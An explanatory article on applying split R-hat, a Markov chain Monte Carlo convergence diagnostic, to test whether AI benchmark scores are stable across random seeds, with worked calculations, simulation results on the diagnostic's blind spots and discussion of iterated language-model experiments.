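# Split R-hat across random seeds as a test of whether AI evaluation results are stable

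## Seeds, evaluation runs and the R-hat statistic

R-hat is a statistic for checking whether several random simulations of the same thing have arrived at the same answer. It compares the variation between the simulations with the variation inside each one. R-hat is close to 1 when the simulations agree and larger when some of them have settled in different places. Split R-hat divides each simulation into a first and a second half before doing the same calculation, which makes it sensitive to change over time as well. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992 for Bayesian statistics, and *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) describes it as probably the most widely used check of its kind.

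Evaluations of AI systems raise a similar problem. An evaluator gives a system a list of items (questions or tasks), calculates the share it solves, then repeats the exercise with a new random seed and gets a different score. The evaluator can compute R-hat from the repeated results, but whether a value near 1 indicates a stable score depends on what the seeds change and what the formula compares.

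### Where the randomness in a run comes from

An evaluation run is one pass through all the items, and its score is the share of items solved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues with automated tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They note that most published scores on such benchmarks come from a single run.

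A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a list of probabilities for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, it draws tokens at random. A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and a sampling seed fixes these draws. When an agent works through many steps, one different token early on can lead to a different solution. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same item often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The agent's tools can also add variation, for instance through timing.

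Greedy decoding does not remove all of this variation, because rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing and the grouping of requests into batches can all change which token comes out as the most probable. At temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B still scored between 19.8% and 25.2% over ten runs with one of the two agent programs in the experiment.

Other seeds act before the evaluation begins. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates three kinds of seed in a task where an agent has to find and pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 grid. The training seed fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the practice maps and the agent's random actions during training. The environment seed fixes where the walls, objects and agent are on the map. The sampling seed fixes the agent's random choices when it is tested. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent on 30 training seeds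 each, then replayed every trained agent three more times with new sampling seeds. For a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, 76% of the apparent variance between training seeds was noise from the replay. Detecting a 10-point gap between the two kinds of agent would take about a hundred training seeds with that verdict, and about ten with the final success rate. A statement that a result "held over five seeds" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the kind of seed and the measure used.

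A language model's training seed often controls only the last stage of training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the order of the training data and the initial values of an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. Decoding is greedy and the benchmark is fixed, so the paper attributes all remaining spread to training. This is right only to the extent that greedy decoding is deterministic on the machine used.

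Sometimes the seed is only a label for a run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran each of six pairings of a coding agent with a model 52 times on one machine-learning task. No code reads the seed number in those runs. The runs differ because the agent, the model and the hosted service behind it behave differently each time. A reader who saw "52 seeds" in a table could easily assume the runs were more controlled than they were.

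### Three properties under one word

People call an evaluation result stable when they mean any of three properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Repeatability is agreement between runs of the same setup with new seeds. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, ten times at temperature 1.0 with their own minimal agent program, and its scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

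A result is robust if it stays about the same when the setup changes. The same model in the same program averaged 20.4% at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1.0. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage point at both temperatures, so the score was about equally repeatable at each, even though the averages differed by 11 points.

Constancy is agreement between results from the same setup at different times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could pin the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but the software builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. They completed the 312 runs of their main experiment within two days in September 2026. Someone who repeats the experiment next year with identical settings may be measuring a different system, and running more seeds on those two days could not have ruled that out.

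### Variance, standard error and intraclass correlation

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean (for a sample of n numbers, one divides the sum by n − 1), and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show over repeated measurements, so it depends on what changes between repetitions. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, the standard error of the ten-run average is 1.0/√10, or about 0.3 points, if every repetition uses the same 500 items. If each repetition also draws 500 fresh items of the same kind, the standard error of a single run is about √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.1 points, treating items as independent.

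*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and video as well as text, reports three runs of one model with different seeds at temperature 0. The standard deviations were below half a point on all five tasks measured. The paper takes this as evidence that the individual scores are reproducible, but warns that it is no basis for judging whether two models differ, because changing the seed does not change which items are in the test.

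An intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, so interpreting it requires knowing what the groups are. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, tested eight models on 20 sets of items, each drawn with its own seed. With each combination of model and test condition as a group, the intraclass correlation was 0.949, which the paper interprets as high reproducibility. But a high value can come from large differences between the groups as well as from small noise. Suppose the seeds contribute a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation is 0.95 if the variance between groups is 19 and 0.5 if it is 1, although the noise in each score is the same.

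### Why statisticians run several chains

In Bayesian statistics, the result of an analysis is a probability distribution called the posterior, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is given the data. For most realistic models, nobody can calculate the posterior's averages exactly or draw independent values from it. The standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which constructs a sequence of random values, each depending on the one before, whose distribution approaches the posterior as the sequence gets longer (Roy, 2019, *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*). The sequence is called a chain, and each value is a draw. Once the distribution of the draws has stopped changing, the chain is stationary, and averages over its draws estimate averages over the posterior.

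Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, estimate the recovery time from influenza using daily counts of pupils in bed over two weeks of an outbreak at a British boarding school. Using four chains with 1,000 retained draws per chain, they estimate a median of 1.85 days and a 90% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.1 days. Because each draw depends on the last, the 4,000 draws carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent draws, called the effective sample size. When they repeated the computation five times, the effective sample size was between 2,457 and 2,818.

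A chain's early draws depend on where it started, so statisticians discard an initial stretch called the warm-up (or "burn-in"). Margossian and Gelman suggest discarding roughly the first half of each chain as an initial default. The sampling program also uses the warm-up to tune its settings.

Discarding the warm-up does not help with a chain that is stuck. If the posterior has two separate peaks, a chain may stay near one of them for a very long time and look settled. Several chains that start far apart are more likely to show the problem, because some may get stuck elsewhere. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches*, recommended drawing the starting points from an "overly dispersed distribution", one wider than the posterior itself. If chains from distant starting points end up covering the same range, the starting point has probably stopped affecting the results.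 Agreement between chains that all began in the same place would be very weak evidence of this.

### The formula, and a calculation by hand

Take M chains with N draws each. The within-chain variance W is the average of the M separate variances, one per chain. For the between-chain variance B, compute the mean of each chain, take the variance of those M means (dividing by M − 1) and multiply by N. Then

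R-hat = √( ( (N − 1)/N × W + B/N ) / W ).

The factor N in B puts B and W on the same scale. The mean of N independent draws has a variance N times smaller than that of a single draw, so if the draws are independent and all the chains sample the same distribution, B and W both estimate the variance of that distribution and R-hat is about 1. The numerator inside the square root estimates the total variance. Vehtari and colleagues explain that R-hat starts high and then falls because, with dispersed starts, the estimate of the total variance is too large at first, while W is too small because no single chain has yet explored the whole distribution. Roy's review omits the square root, so a value of 1.21 there corresponds to 1.1 here.

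Suppose chain A is 2, 4, 4, 6 and chain B is 5, 7, 7, 9, so N = 4 and M = 2. The means are 4 and 7. Each chain has squared distances of 4, 0, 0 and 4 from its own mean, which gives a variance of 8/3, so W = 2.67. The overall mean is 5.5 and each chain mean is 1.5 away from it, so the between-chain variance is 4 × (2.25 + 2.25)/1 = 18. The estimated total variance is 3/4 × 2.67 + 18/4 = 6.5. R-hat is √(6.5/2.67) = 1.56, which is far above 1, as expected for two chains that barely overlap.

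If both chains had a mean of 4, the between-chain variance would be 0 and R-hat would be √(3/4) ≈ 0.87. R-hat can therefore be slightly below 1, or further below 1 when the chains are very short.

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) writes the same formula as √(1 + (B − W)/(NW)), which makes the role of N easier to see. With 1,000 draws per chain, the between-chain variance B has to reach about 21 times W before R-hat gets to 1.01. This tolerance makes sense for Markov chains because dependence between successive draws makes the chain means vary more than means of independent draws would.

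### Why the chains are split

Suppose one chain rises through 1, 2, 3, 4 and another falls through 4, 3, 2, 1. Neither is stationary, but both have a mean of 2.5, so B = 0 and R-hat is 0.87, the lowest value possible with four draws per chain. The manual for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, gives this pattern as the reason for splitting chains.

Splitting each chain in half gives four short chains, (1, 2), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (2, 1), with means 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5. With N = 2 and M = 4, every half has a variance of 0.5, and B = 2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.67. The total is 1/2 × 0.5 + 2.67/2 = 1.58, so split R-hat is √(1.58/0.5) = 1.78. Two chains that are both 1, 2, 3, 4 also give 0.87 before splitting and 1.78 after. For long chains with a steady, noiseless trend, the plain value is almost exactly 1 and the split value is about 2.24.

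It is less clear how often this matters in Bayesian practice. Bob Carpenter (2026) writes in *The high cost of split R-hat* that he knows of one example, since lost, in which splitting revealed a failure that the plain version missed. As far as he knows, nobody in his circle has seen this happen with the sampler that Stan uses. Splitting also raises R-hat. R-hat² is approximately 1 + M/ESS, where M is the number of chains and ESS is their combined effective sample size. Splitting doubles M and leaves ESS unchanged, so four chains with an ESS of 400 have an R-hat of about 1.005 when whole and 1.01 when split. Meeting a fixed cut-off therefore takes about twice as many draws.

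### How close to 1 is close enough

The oldest of the usual cut-offs is 1.1, though sources differ slightly on its origin. Stan's manual credits Gelman and Rubin's 1992 work, while Roy and Carpenter point to the later textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*. *Rhat*, Bürkner and Vehtari's help page for a function in Stan's R interface, sets the limit at 1.05. Vehtari and colleagues proposed 1.01, with a minimum of four chains, because they had seen R-hat fall below 1.1 well before the chains had converged. By Carpenter's approximation, 1.1 is lenient enough that four unsplit chains pass with a combined effective sample size of only 20.

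Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* now recommends fully trusting a result only if R-hat is below 1.01, but accepts values below 1.1 in early exploratory work. Stan also now reports the larger of two rank-based versions of R-hat instead of the plain formula. Vehtari and colleagues introduced these versions because the plain formula misses some convergence failures, including chains that differ only in spread.

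None of these cut-offs comes from a significance test. Simpson (2019), in *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die*, calls 1.01 "fairly arbitrary", although he co-wrote the paper that recommends it. He compares R-hat to a car's fuel light, because a driver should get petrol when the light is on but still check the gauge when it is off. R-hat also can't be safely converted into a margin of error. The astronomy textbook says 1.2 suggests that intervals might be about 20% too wide, but Vehtari and colleagues reject this as a general rule because the variance between chains can shrink and then grow again.

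### Two ways to put evaluation results into the formula

The formula needs only a table of numbers with chains along one axis and draws along the other. Evaluation results can fill such a table in two ways.

In item-level R-hat, each seed's run is a chain and the outcome on each item is a draw, usually 1 for solved and 0 for not solved. The ten runs of DeepSWE-preview on 500 items would make ten chains of 500 draws. Each chain's mean is that run's score, and B reflects how far apart the runs' scores are. Splitting the chains compares the first 250 items with the last 250, in whatever order the benchmark lists them.

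In score-level R-hat, a chain is a series of complete runs made one after another, and each run's score is a draw. The same ten runs would make a single chain of ten draws if someone made them in sequence and recorded the order. Here, splitting the chain does compare earlier results with later ones, because it sets the first five scores against the last five. But score-level R-hat takes much more computation, since four chains of ten draws require 40 complete runs, or 20,000 attempts at an item on this benchmark.

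## Simulation studies of R-hat: which failures it catches and misses

Nobody knows the right answer for a realistic posterior in advance, so it is hard to say how often a passing R-hat is wrong. Statisticians therefore test R-hat on simulated chains with deliberate flaws, or on distributions simple enough to work out by other means. In many of these tests, R-hat was close to 1 even though the chains were clearly wrong, and most of the reasons could also apply to AI evaluations.

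### Unequal spread and extreme values

Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws each and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. In one scenario, three chains had the same normal distribution, while the fourth had the same mean but only a third of the variance, like a chain that has stayed near the middle and missed the tails. Split R-hat was well under 1.1 every time and missed the problem, because B depends only on the chains' means, which were equal. The counterpart in an evaluation would be one series of runs whose scores have the same average as the other series but vary much less.

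In another scenario, Vehtari and colleagues drew four chains from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. They moved one chain two units to the right, the distance between the curve's lower and upper quartiles. Split R-hat was again very close to 1, because a few enormous draws made W so large that the shift barely affected the result. In an evaluation that records the cost of each item, a few extremely expensive attempts could likewise keep split R-hat near 1 even when one seed's typical attempt is much more expensive than the others'.

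To repair this second failure, Vehtari and colleagues replace each draw with its rank among the draws from all chains, then convert the ranks to the corresponding values from a normal distribution. The largest of 4,000 draws then gets the same modest value whether it was 50 or 50 million, and the shift shows up in B. Ranking does not help with unequal spread, because a narrow chain centred in the same place still has an average rank in the middle. For that problem, they "fold" the draws before ranking them, replacing each with its distance from the overall median. Draws from the narrow chain lie closer to the median, so its folded mean is lower than the others' and B rises. They recommend calculating R-hat both ways and reporting the larger value, which caught both problems in the simulations.

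They also ask for an effective sample size above 400, a figure based on experience and simulations. R-hat relies on variance estimates, which are poor when the chains contain little independent information. They therefore want at least 50 effective draws per half-chain, which comes to 400 for four chains split in half. If each draw is the score of a complete evaluation run, a handful of runs falls far short of 400.

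### How large a difference has to be

Vehtari and colleagues also varied the size of the problem, using independent normal draws. These are the smallest defects that R-hat picked up:

| Defect | Cut-off 1.01 | Cut-off 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains follow the same linear trend (split R-hat) | Trend accounts for 2% of the variance | 30% of the variance |
| One chain has a different mean (split R-hat) | A third of a standard deviation | One standard deviation |
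| One chain has a smaller spread (folded split R-hat) | Standard deviation below 3/4 of the others' | Below 1/4 of the others' |

The formula also gives R-hat when one chain has a different mean. Splitting turns one shifted chain out of four into two shifted half-chains out of eight. If the shift is d standard deviations, the variance of the eight means is about 0.21d², so R-hat is about √(1 + 0.21d²). This gives 1.01 for a shift of a third of a standard deviation and 1.10 for a shift of one. The result doesn't depend on chain length, so a chain that is permanently off by a quarter of a standard deviation will pass a threshold of 1.01 however long it runs. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent is a seed whose score is lower than the others' by a margin that is small compared with the variation between items but large enough to change a ranking of models.

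### Passing with too few draws

R-hat can also be low by chance. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, Vats and Knudson (2020) sampled from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. They ran three chains of 150 steps and kept the last 75 draws of each. R-hat was 1.0053, below even the strict cut-off of 1.01, yet the curve they estimated from these draws was far from the true one. With only three chains, B is very unreliable because its standard deviation is about as large as its expected value. An evaluator who makes three runs could likewise get similar scores by chance and conclude that the score hardly varies.

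In another experiment, Vats and Knudson ran five chains on a simple process and stopped once R-hat fell below 1.0016. Over 500 repetitions, some simulations stopped almost immediately and others only after more than 30,000 steps. To fix this, they replaced the between-chain variance B with an estimate based on the averages of short batches of successive draws, since there are many more batches than chains. This made the stopping times much more consistent.

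Most users apply a far looser cut-off. Vats and Knudson randomly sampled 100 papers that cited Gelman and Rubin's article in 2017. Of these, ten used a cut-off higher than 1.1, 43 used 1.1, 11 used 1.05 and 12 used 1.01.

Vats and Knudson also prove the approximation that Carpenter uses, R-hat² ≈ 1 + M/ESS. If σ² is the variance of the target distribution, the mean of one chain has a variance of σ² divided by that chain's own effective sample size, which is ESS/M. B/N estimates the variance of a chain mean and W estimates σ², so their ratio, which is roughly the amount by which R-hat² exceeds 1, is about M/ESS. (For independent draws, the ESS is just the number of draws.)

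They suggest choosing a cut-off based on the precision one wants. A 95% interval for the mean that is a tenth of a standard deviation wide requires an ESS of 1,537, which corresponds to a cut-off of 1.000976 for three chains. With that cut-off and their improved estimate in place of B, the t-distribution example ran for 2,350 steps and gave a better curve.

### Chains that agree on the wrong answer

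More draws and a stricter cut-off do not help R-hat detect a part of the distribution that every chain has missed. Vats and Knudson ran five chains on a distribution with two equally weighted peaks, at 0 and 10. They started every chain at the first peak and used steps too small to cross the gap easily. After 4,100 steps, even their improved R-hat was below 1.0016, although no chain had found the second peak.

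Starting the chains far apart makes it less likely that they all end up at the same peak, but doesn't rule it out. In *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024) ran three chains of 1,000 draws on a distribution with peaks at −2 and 2, with starting points drawn from a much wider normal distribution. In one run, the chains settled at different peaks and R-hat detected the problem. In another, all three happened to start near the same peak, and R-hat fell towards values that would pass. If each chain is equally likely to end up at either peak, three chains all end up at the same one a quarter of the time, and four chains an eighth of the time.

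*The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) calculates R-hat for every pair of chains and links the pairs that agree. Two separate groups of linked chains suggest two peaks in the distribution, which is more informative than a single high R-hat for all the chains. But when all the chains are linked, the graph looks the same whether they have explored the whole distribution or are all stuck at one peak. For at least two chains to find each peak, there must be at least twice as many chains as peaks, and in practice more, because chance does not distribute the chains evenly.

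If every run of an evaluation used a prompt that kept the system from using a tool it needs, the scores would be similar across runs but far below what the system can do.

Chains can also give the same wrong answer after a very long run. Vehtari and colleagues fitted a standard teaching model of treatment effects in eight schools, written in a form that is hard to sample from. They ran four chains of 400,000 steps, discarded the first half and kept every 200th remaining draw. Split R-hat and the effective sample size both looked fine. But the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the one they got by writing the model in an easier form, because all four chains had sampled one narrow region poorly. Rank plots and warnings specific to Stan's sampler still showed the problem. A similar failure in AI evaluation would be a grading script that rejects certain correct answers,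 which would lower every seed's score by a similar amount.

*Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that a stricter R-hat cut-off does not always catch a wrong estimate, even though it might have helped in Vehtari and colleagues' example. The paper considers a sampler that proposes each new value from a fixed distribution, regardless of the chain's current value. For some targets with many unknown quantities, R-hat passes with high probability at any fixed cut-off above 1 while the estimate is still wrong.

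### Differences in shape

Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* that R-hat can miss differences between chains even with ranking and folding. They simulated three chains from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on the right, and a fourth from a flat distribution, all with the same mean and the same average distance from the median. The rank-based R-hat did not detect the difference, though they concede that such cases may never come up in practice. In an evaluation with graded answers, two seeds could have the same average mark and a similar typical spread while only one of them occasionally produces a disastrous answer.

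Local R-hat at a value x is the ordinary R-hat computed after replacing each draw with 1 if it is at most x and 0 otherwise, so it compares the chains' shares of ones. The largest result over all x gives a single number. With unlimited draws, this number is 1 only if all the chains have the same distribution. An evaluation that marks each item as solved or unsolved already produces draws in this 0/1 form.

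Moins and colleagues also calculated how often converged chains fail by chance. With four chains and a cut-off of 1.01, local R-hat at a given x gives a false alarm 57% of the time if the ESS is 100, and 4% if it is 400. So although the 1.01 cut-off did not come from a significance test, it is close to a 5% test for four unsplit chains with an ESS of 400. At the same ESS, the cut-off that gives 5% false alarms rises with the number of chains, to 1.017 for eight and 1.144 for 100. The maximum of local R-hat over all x is more likely to be high by chance, so they use a cut-off of 1.02 for it with four chains.

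R-hat usually applies to one quantity at a time, so it can miss differences in how two quantities vary together. For example, two evaluation seeds could give the same share of items solved and the same average cost, but the expensive attempts could mostly succeed under one seed and mostly fail under the other. Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *R**, train a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) to predict which chain a draw came from, using all the quantities at once. They divide its accuracy on new draws by the accuracy of random guessing. The result is near 1 if the chains are indistinguishable.

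### Many short chains

R-hat can also stay high after the chains have converged. Graphics processors can run hundreds of chains at once, so each chain can be very short. In *Nested R̂*, Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) ran 512 chains on a test distribution with two unknown quantities. After the warm-up, one draw per chain was enough to reach their target precision, whereas with four chains they needed 200 to 400 draws per chain. Yet ordinary R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain, because R-hat compares the means of single chains, and adding more chains doesn't make each mean less noisy.

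The variance of the chain means has two parts. One comes from the starting points and disappears as they stop affecting the chains. The other is the random variation that would remain between chains with the same starting point, and it shrinks only if the chains get longer. R-hat measures both together, although only the first indicates a failure to converge.

Nested R-hat reduces the random part of the variance by starting a group of chains at each starting point and comparing the group averages. With 128 chains in a group, this part is 128 times smaller, while the part due to the starting point stays the same. If each chain contributes one draw, nested R-hat is about √(1 + 1/128), or 1.004, once the chains have converged.

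The same false alarm could occur in an evaluation with many seeds but only a few items per run, where the overall average is precise even though the individual scores vary widely. Reveron-Fonseca's replays of trained agents had a similar nested design, with several sampling seeds for each training seed.

Nested R-hat still passes chains that agree on a wrong answer. Margossian and colleagues prove that, for a normal target, it is reliable only if the starting points are spread widely enough relative to the distance between their centre and the true mean. If an evaluator changes only the sampling seed, every run starts from the same setup, so agreement between the runs does not rule out a fault in that setup.

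### What splitting adds and what it costs

In the simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, only split R-hat detected a trend that all four chains shared, down to the limits in the table above. In AI evaluation, the equivalent is a hosted model that gets steadily worse during every series of runs.

The arguments against splitting are the doubled number of draws and Carpenter's experience. He knows of no failure of NUTS (the No-U-Turn Sampler, which Stan uses) that only split R-hat caught. He raised the question while working on a new sampler that updates R-hat after every step. Plain R-hat needs only running totals for this, whereas split R-hat would require storing far too many draws. Carpenter also seldom needs an ESS much above 100, so he finds the 400 implied by a split R-hat below 1.01 perhaps a bit too conservative.

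Such failures have also been reported outside NUTS. In *Never blindly trust Rhat for convergence in a Bayesian analysis !*, Kery (2020) showed an ecology mailing list chains that had clearly not converged despite passing plain R-hat. Another member, Ken Kellner, replied that split R-hat should catch the problem, because the first halves of the chains differed so much from the second halves. Nobody in the discussion reported the split value. The chains probably came from JAGS, which uses samplers other than NUTS. Kery (2025) posted more plots of this kind in *why it's not enough to scan values of (simple) Rhat blindly*, but could not remember where they came from. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that Carpenter's experience with NUTS may not apply to other samplers.

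The need for twice as many draws also depends on keeping the cut-off fixed. Splitting four chains produces eight, and by Moins and colleagues' formula, R-hat for eight converged chains with a combined ESS of 400 exceeds 1.01 about a third of the time. Raising the cut-off to 1.017 brings the false alarm rate back to 5% without extra draws, but makes the test somewhat less sensitive to a single chain with a different mean. In long chains, the mean has to shift by about 0.40 standard deviations for split R-hat to exceed 1.017, compared with 0.28 for plain R-hat to exceed 1.01.

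The estimated effective sample size can also reveal a shared trend in long chains, because a trend makes successive draws more alike and so lowers the estimate. Vehtari and colleagues found that this estimate was more sensitive than split R-hat in large samples but less sensitive in small ones. Complete evaluation runs are expensive, so a series of them is usually short, which makes the case for splitting stronger than it is for Stan's long chains.

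## Whether repeated evaluation runs form a Markov chain

R-hat suits chains of dependent draws that start far apart and share one distribution after a warm-up. An ordinary benchmark run doesn't fit this description, though some other experiments with language models fit it quite well.

### An ordinary benchmark run

On most benchmarks, the model starts each item with a fresh context, so it cannot see earlier items, and whether it solved item 17 has no effect on item 18. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which tests how language models choose between software tools, ensures this by restarting the text-generating model between trials, each of which can last ten rounds. The paper runs 200 trials for each of five seeds, treats all 1,000 outcomes as independent, and pools them into a single confidence interval.

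Independent draws are not a problem for R-hat, since every sampler aims to produce them. But a benchmark run does not converge to anything. The model does not change between the first item and the last, so discarding the first half of the run as a warm-up would only lose half of the test. The draws within a run also don't share a distribution, because item 1 may be easy and item 2 nearly impossible. Two runs do share the probability of solving each particular item.

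Every language model is a Markov chain in one sense, but that sense does not support treating repeated evaluation runs as one. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues treat the text in the context window (the longest stretch of text that the model can read at once) as the chain's current state. Each new token changes the state and, once the window is full, also pushes out the oldest token. They prove that this chain has a single stationary distribution, which does not depend on the prompt. A toy model that writes only 0s and 1s needed about 300 steps to reach it at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, while at temperature 0.2 a million steps were not enough. A benchmark answer normally ends long before the chain reaches this distribution, at which point the output would no longer depend on the question.

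### Terminating and steady-state simulations

A standard distinction from the simulation of queues and factories applies here. *Output Analysis for Simulations* (Nakayama, 2006) calls a simulation terminating if a natural event ends it. Its example is a cash machine in a bank lobby that is open from nine to five. The lobby is empty at the start of each day, and the bank might want to know the average number of customers per day. That average should include the effect of starting with an empty lobby, so the effect is not an error.

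A steady-state simulation estimates long-run behaviour, such as the average wait at a cash machine that is open around the clock. The output distribution approaches the same limit from any initial conditions, but starting with an empty lobby distorts the early output. Glynn (2005), in *Initial Transient Problem for Steady-State Output Analysis*, describes handling this early period as a central problem in planning such simulations. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a steady-state simulation, which is why it needs a warm-up. A benchmark run is a terminating simulation, since it starts from a specified prompt and ends after the last item.

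The cash machine example also shows how the two versions of R-hat differ. When the machine is open only from nine to five, the waiting times of successive customers have no steady state, because the first customer of each day never has to wait. Nakayama points out that the daily averages may still have one, unless they depend on the weekday or the season. Item outcomes are like the waiting times, because the list of items starts again with every run, and run scores are like the daily averages. A series of scores is stationary as long as the system stays the same, which can't be assumed with a hosted model. If every run also starts afresh, the series is stationary from the first score and needs no warm-up, so score-level R-hat can check for change over time, but there is no convergence to check.

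### A new seed is not a distant starting point

For terminating simulations, Nakayama recommends independent repetitions that start from the same initial conditions but use separate stretches of random numbers. An evaluator who changes only the sampling seed does this. These runs lack the dispersed starting points that Gelman and Rubin recommended.

Ten runs with the same prompt and files all start from the same point, so they cannot show whether the starting point matters, however different their random numbers are. The evaluator could vary the start by rewording the instructions or changing the files. In a steady-state simulation, changing the starting point should make no difference in the long run. In a benchmark run, it may well change the results without anything having gone wrong, because the evaluator is now measuring a different setup. Varying the start would test robustness, whereas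 new sampling seeds test repeatability.

An environment seed does change the starting point. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid task, for instance, it moves the walls, the objects and the agent. But if the evaluator wants the average success rate over maps of this kind, the seeds sample from the distribution being measured, and dispersed starting points would have to come from a wider one.

### When each answer becomes the next prompt

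The analogy is much closer when the model's answer determines its next prompt. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths tried to measure GPT-4's prior, the probabilities it assigns to a quantity's possible values before it is given any data. In one task, GPT-4 was told how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and 16 unexposed ones, then estimated how strongly the protein and the background conditions each affected the gene. A program generated new random data from these estimates and put them in the next prompt. If each answer is a random draw from the posterior given the data in the prompt, this procedure is Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, and the stationary distribution of the answers is the prior.

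Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1, with 25 from each of four starting points (every combination of the strengths 0.3 and 0.7). They judged convergence with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. By this test, the chains had converged by step 7 when the protein could activate the gene and by step 8 when it could suppress it. They list the starting values under the heading "seeds".

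Here the draws depend on each other, the starting points differ and there is a warm-up to discard. Ordinary R-hat would still be very noisy, because only about five draws per chain remain after step 7. Margossian and colleagues' nested R-hat suits the design better, because each starting point already has a group of chains. With one draw per chain, nested R-hat would be about √(1 + 1/25), or 1.02, once the chains had converged.

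In another of their tasks, GPT-4 saw the result of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. The program then simulated ten new flips with that probability of heads. Over the 12 steps, the predictions gradually moved towards 0 or 100 heads. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this U-shaped distribution as GPT-4's prior. They also list the coin chains as converging after a single step, even though the predictions kept moving. If that figure comes from the same Mann-Whitney test, the likely reason is that the test, like plain R-hat, is poor at detecting values that spread evenly in both directions.

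*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a different explanation for the U shape. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it sees, so that 3 heads out of 10 becomes 30 out of 100. Each of the next ten flips has a 30% chance of heads, so the proportion can move up or down by chance. A chain that reaches 0 or 10 heads stays there. The expected proportion is the same at every step, so a chain that starts with 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails. The histogram is U-shaped even though the model has no prior about coins.

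To tell the two explanations apart, Cui and Yu varied the starting value from 0 to 10 heads. GPT-4o-mini's final distribution depended on the starting value and closely followed this formula. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, each model's final distribution was much the same whatever the starting value, and none was U-shaped. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their explanation of the 2024 result is plausible but unproven.

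Repeating the experiment with new random seeds and the same starting value would have given the same misleading histogram. Nested R-hat can detect the problem, but only if the starting points are far enough apart. Suppose many chains start at each of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the values that Zhu and Griffiths used for the coin, and all end up stuck. The variance of the three group means is 0.04 and the average variance within a group is 0.223, so nested R-hat is √(1 + 0.04/0.223) = 1.09, which is below the old cut-off of 1.1. With Cui and Yu's eleven starting values it would be 1.32, which is above the cut-off.

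Ordinary R-hat would usually detect these chains even if they all started from the same value. Stuck chains no longer vary, so the within-chain variance W is 0. R-hat is then infinite if some chains are stuck at each end, and undefined (0/0) if all are stuck at the same end.

GPT-4o is a harder case because its chains ended at all heads whatever the starting value. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o avoids predicting 0 heads, so a chain can get stuck only at all heads. Chains from widely dispersed starting points therefore agree, but they reveal little about how biased GPT-4o takes coins to be.

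### Rewriting and revising

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) directly measured how much of the starting point remains. They gave a language model a human-written text, passed the output to a new copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. The model was told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each of six models and each instruction, they used 20 starting texts with five seeds per text, so the effect of the starting text can be separated from that of the seed.

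They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its toxicity, from the same property of the starting text. A slope of 0 means the starting text no longer matters, and a slope of 1 means differences between starting texts persist in full. The starting text's influence faded most when the model had to continue the text and least when it had to rephrase it. Unlike R-hat, the line also gives an estimate of the value the chains approach, which is the intercept divided by one minus the slope. But this estimate assumes that all chains approach the same value, and with the two Llama 3 models the scores for positive tone split into two peaks.

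Their results also illustrate why it matters whether one treats the process as terminating or steady-state. On the "take inspiration" task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Someone who uses the model once needs the first result, so it would be a mistake to discard it as warm-up.

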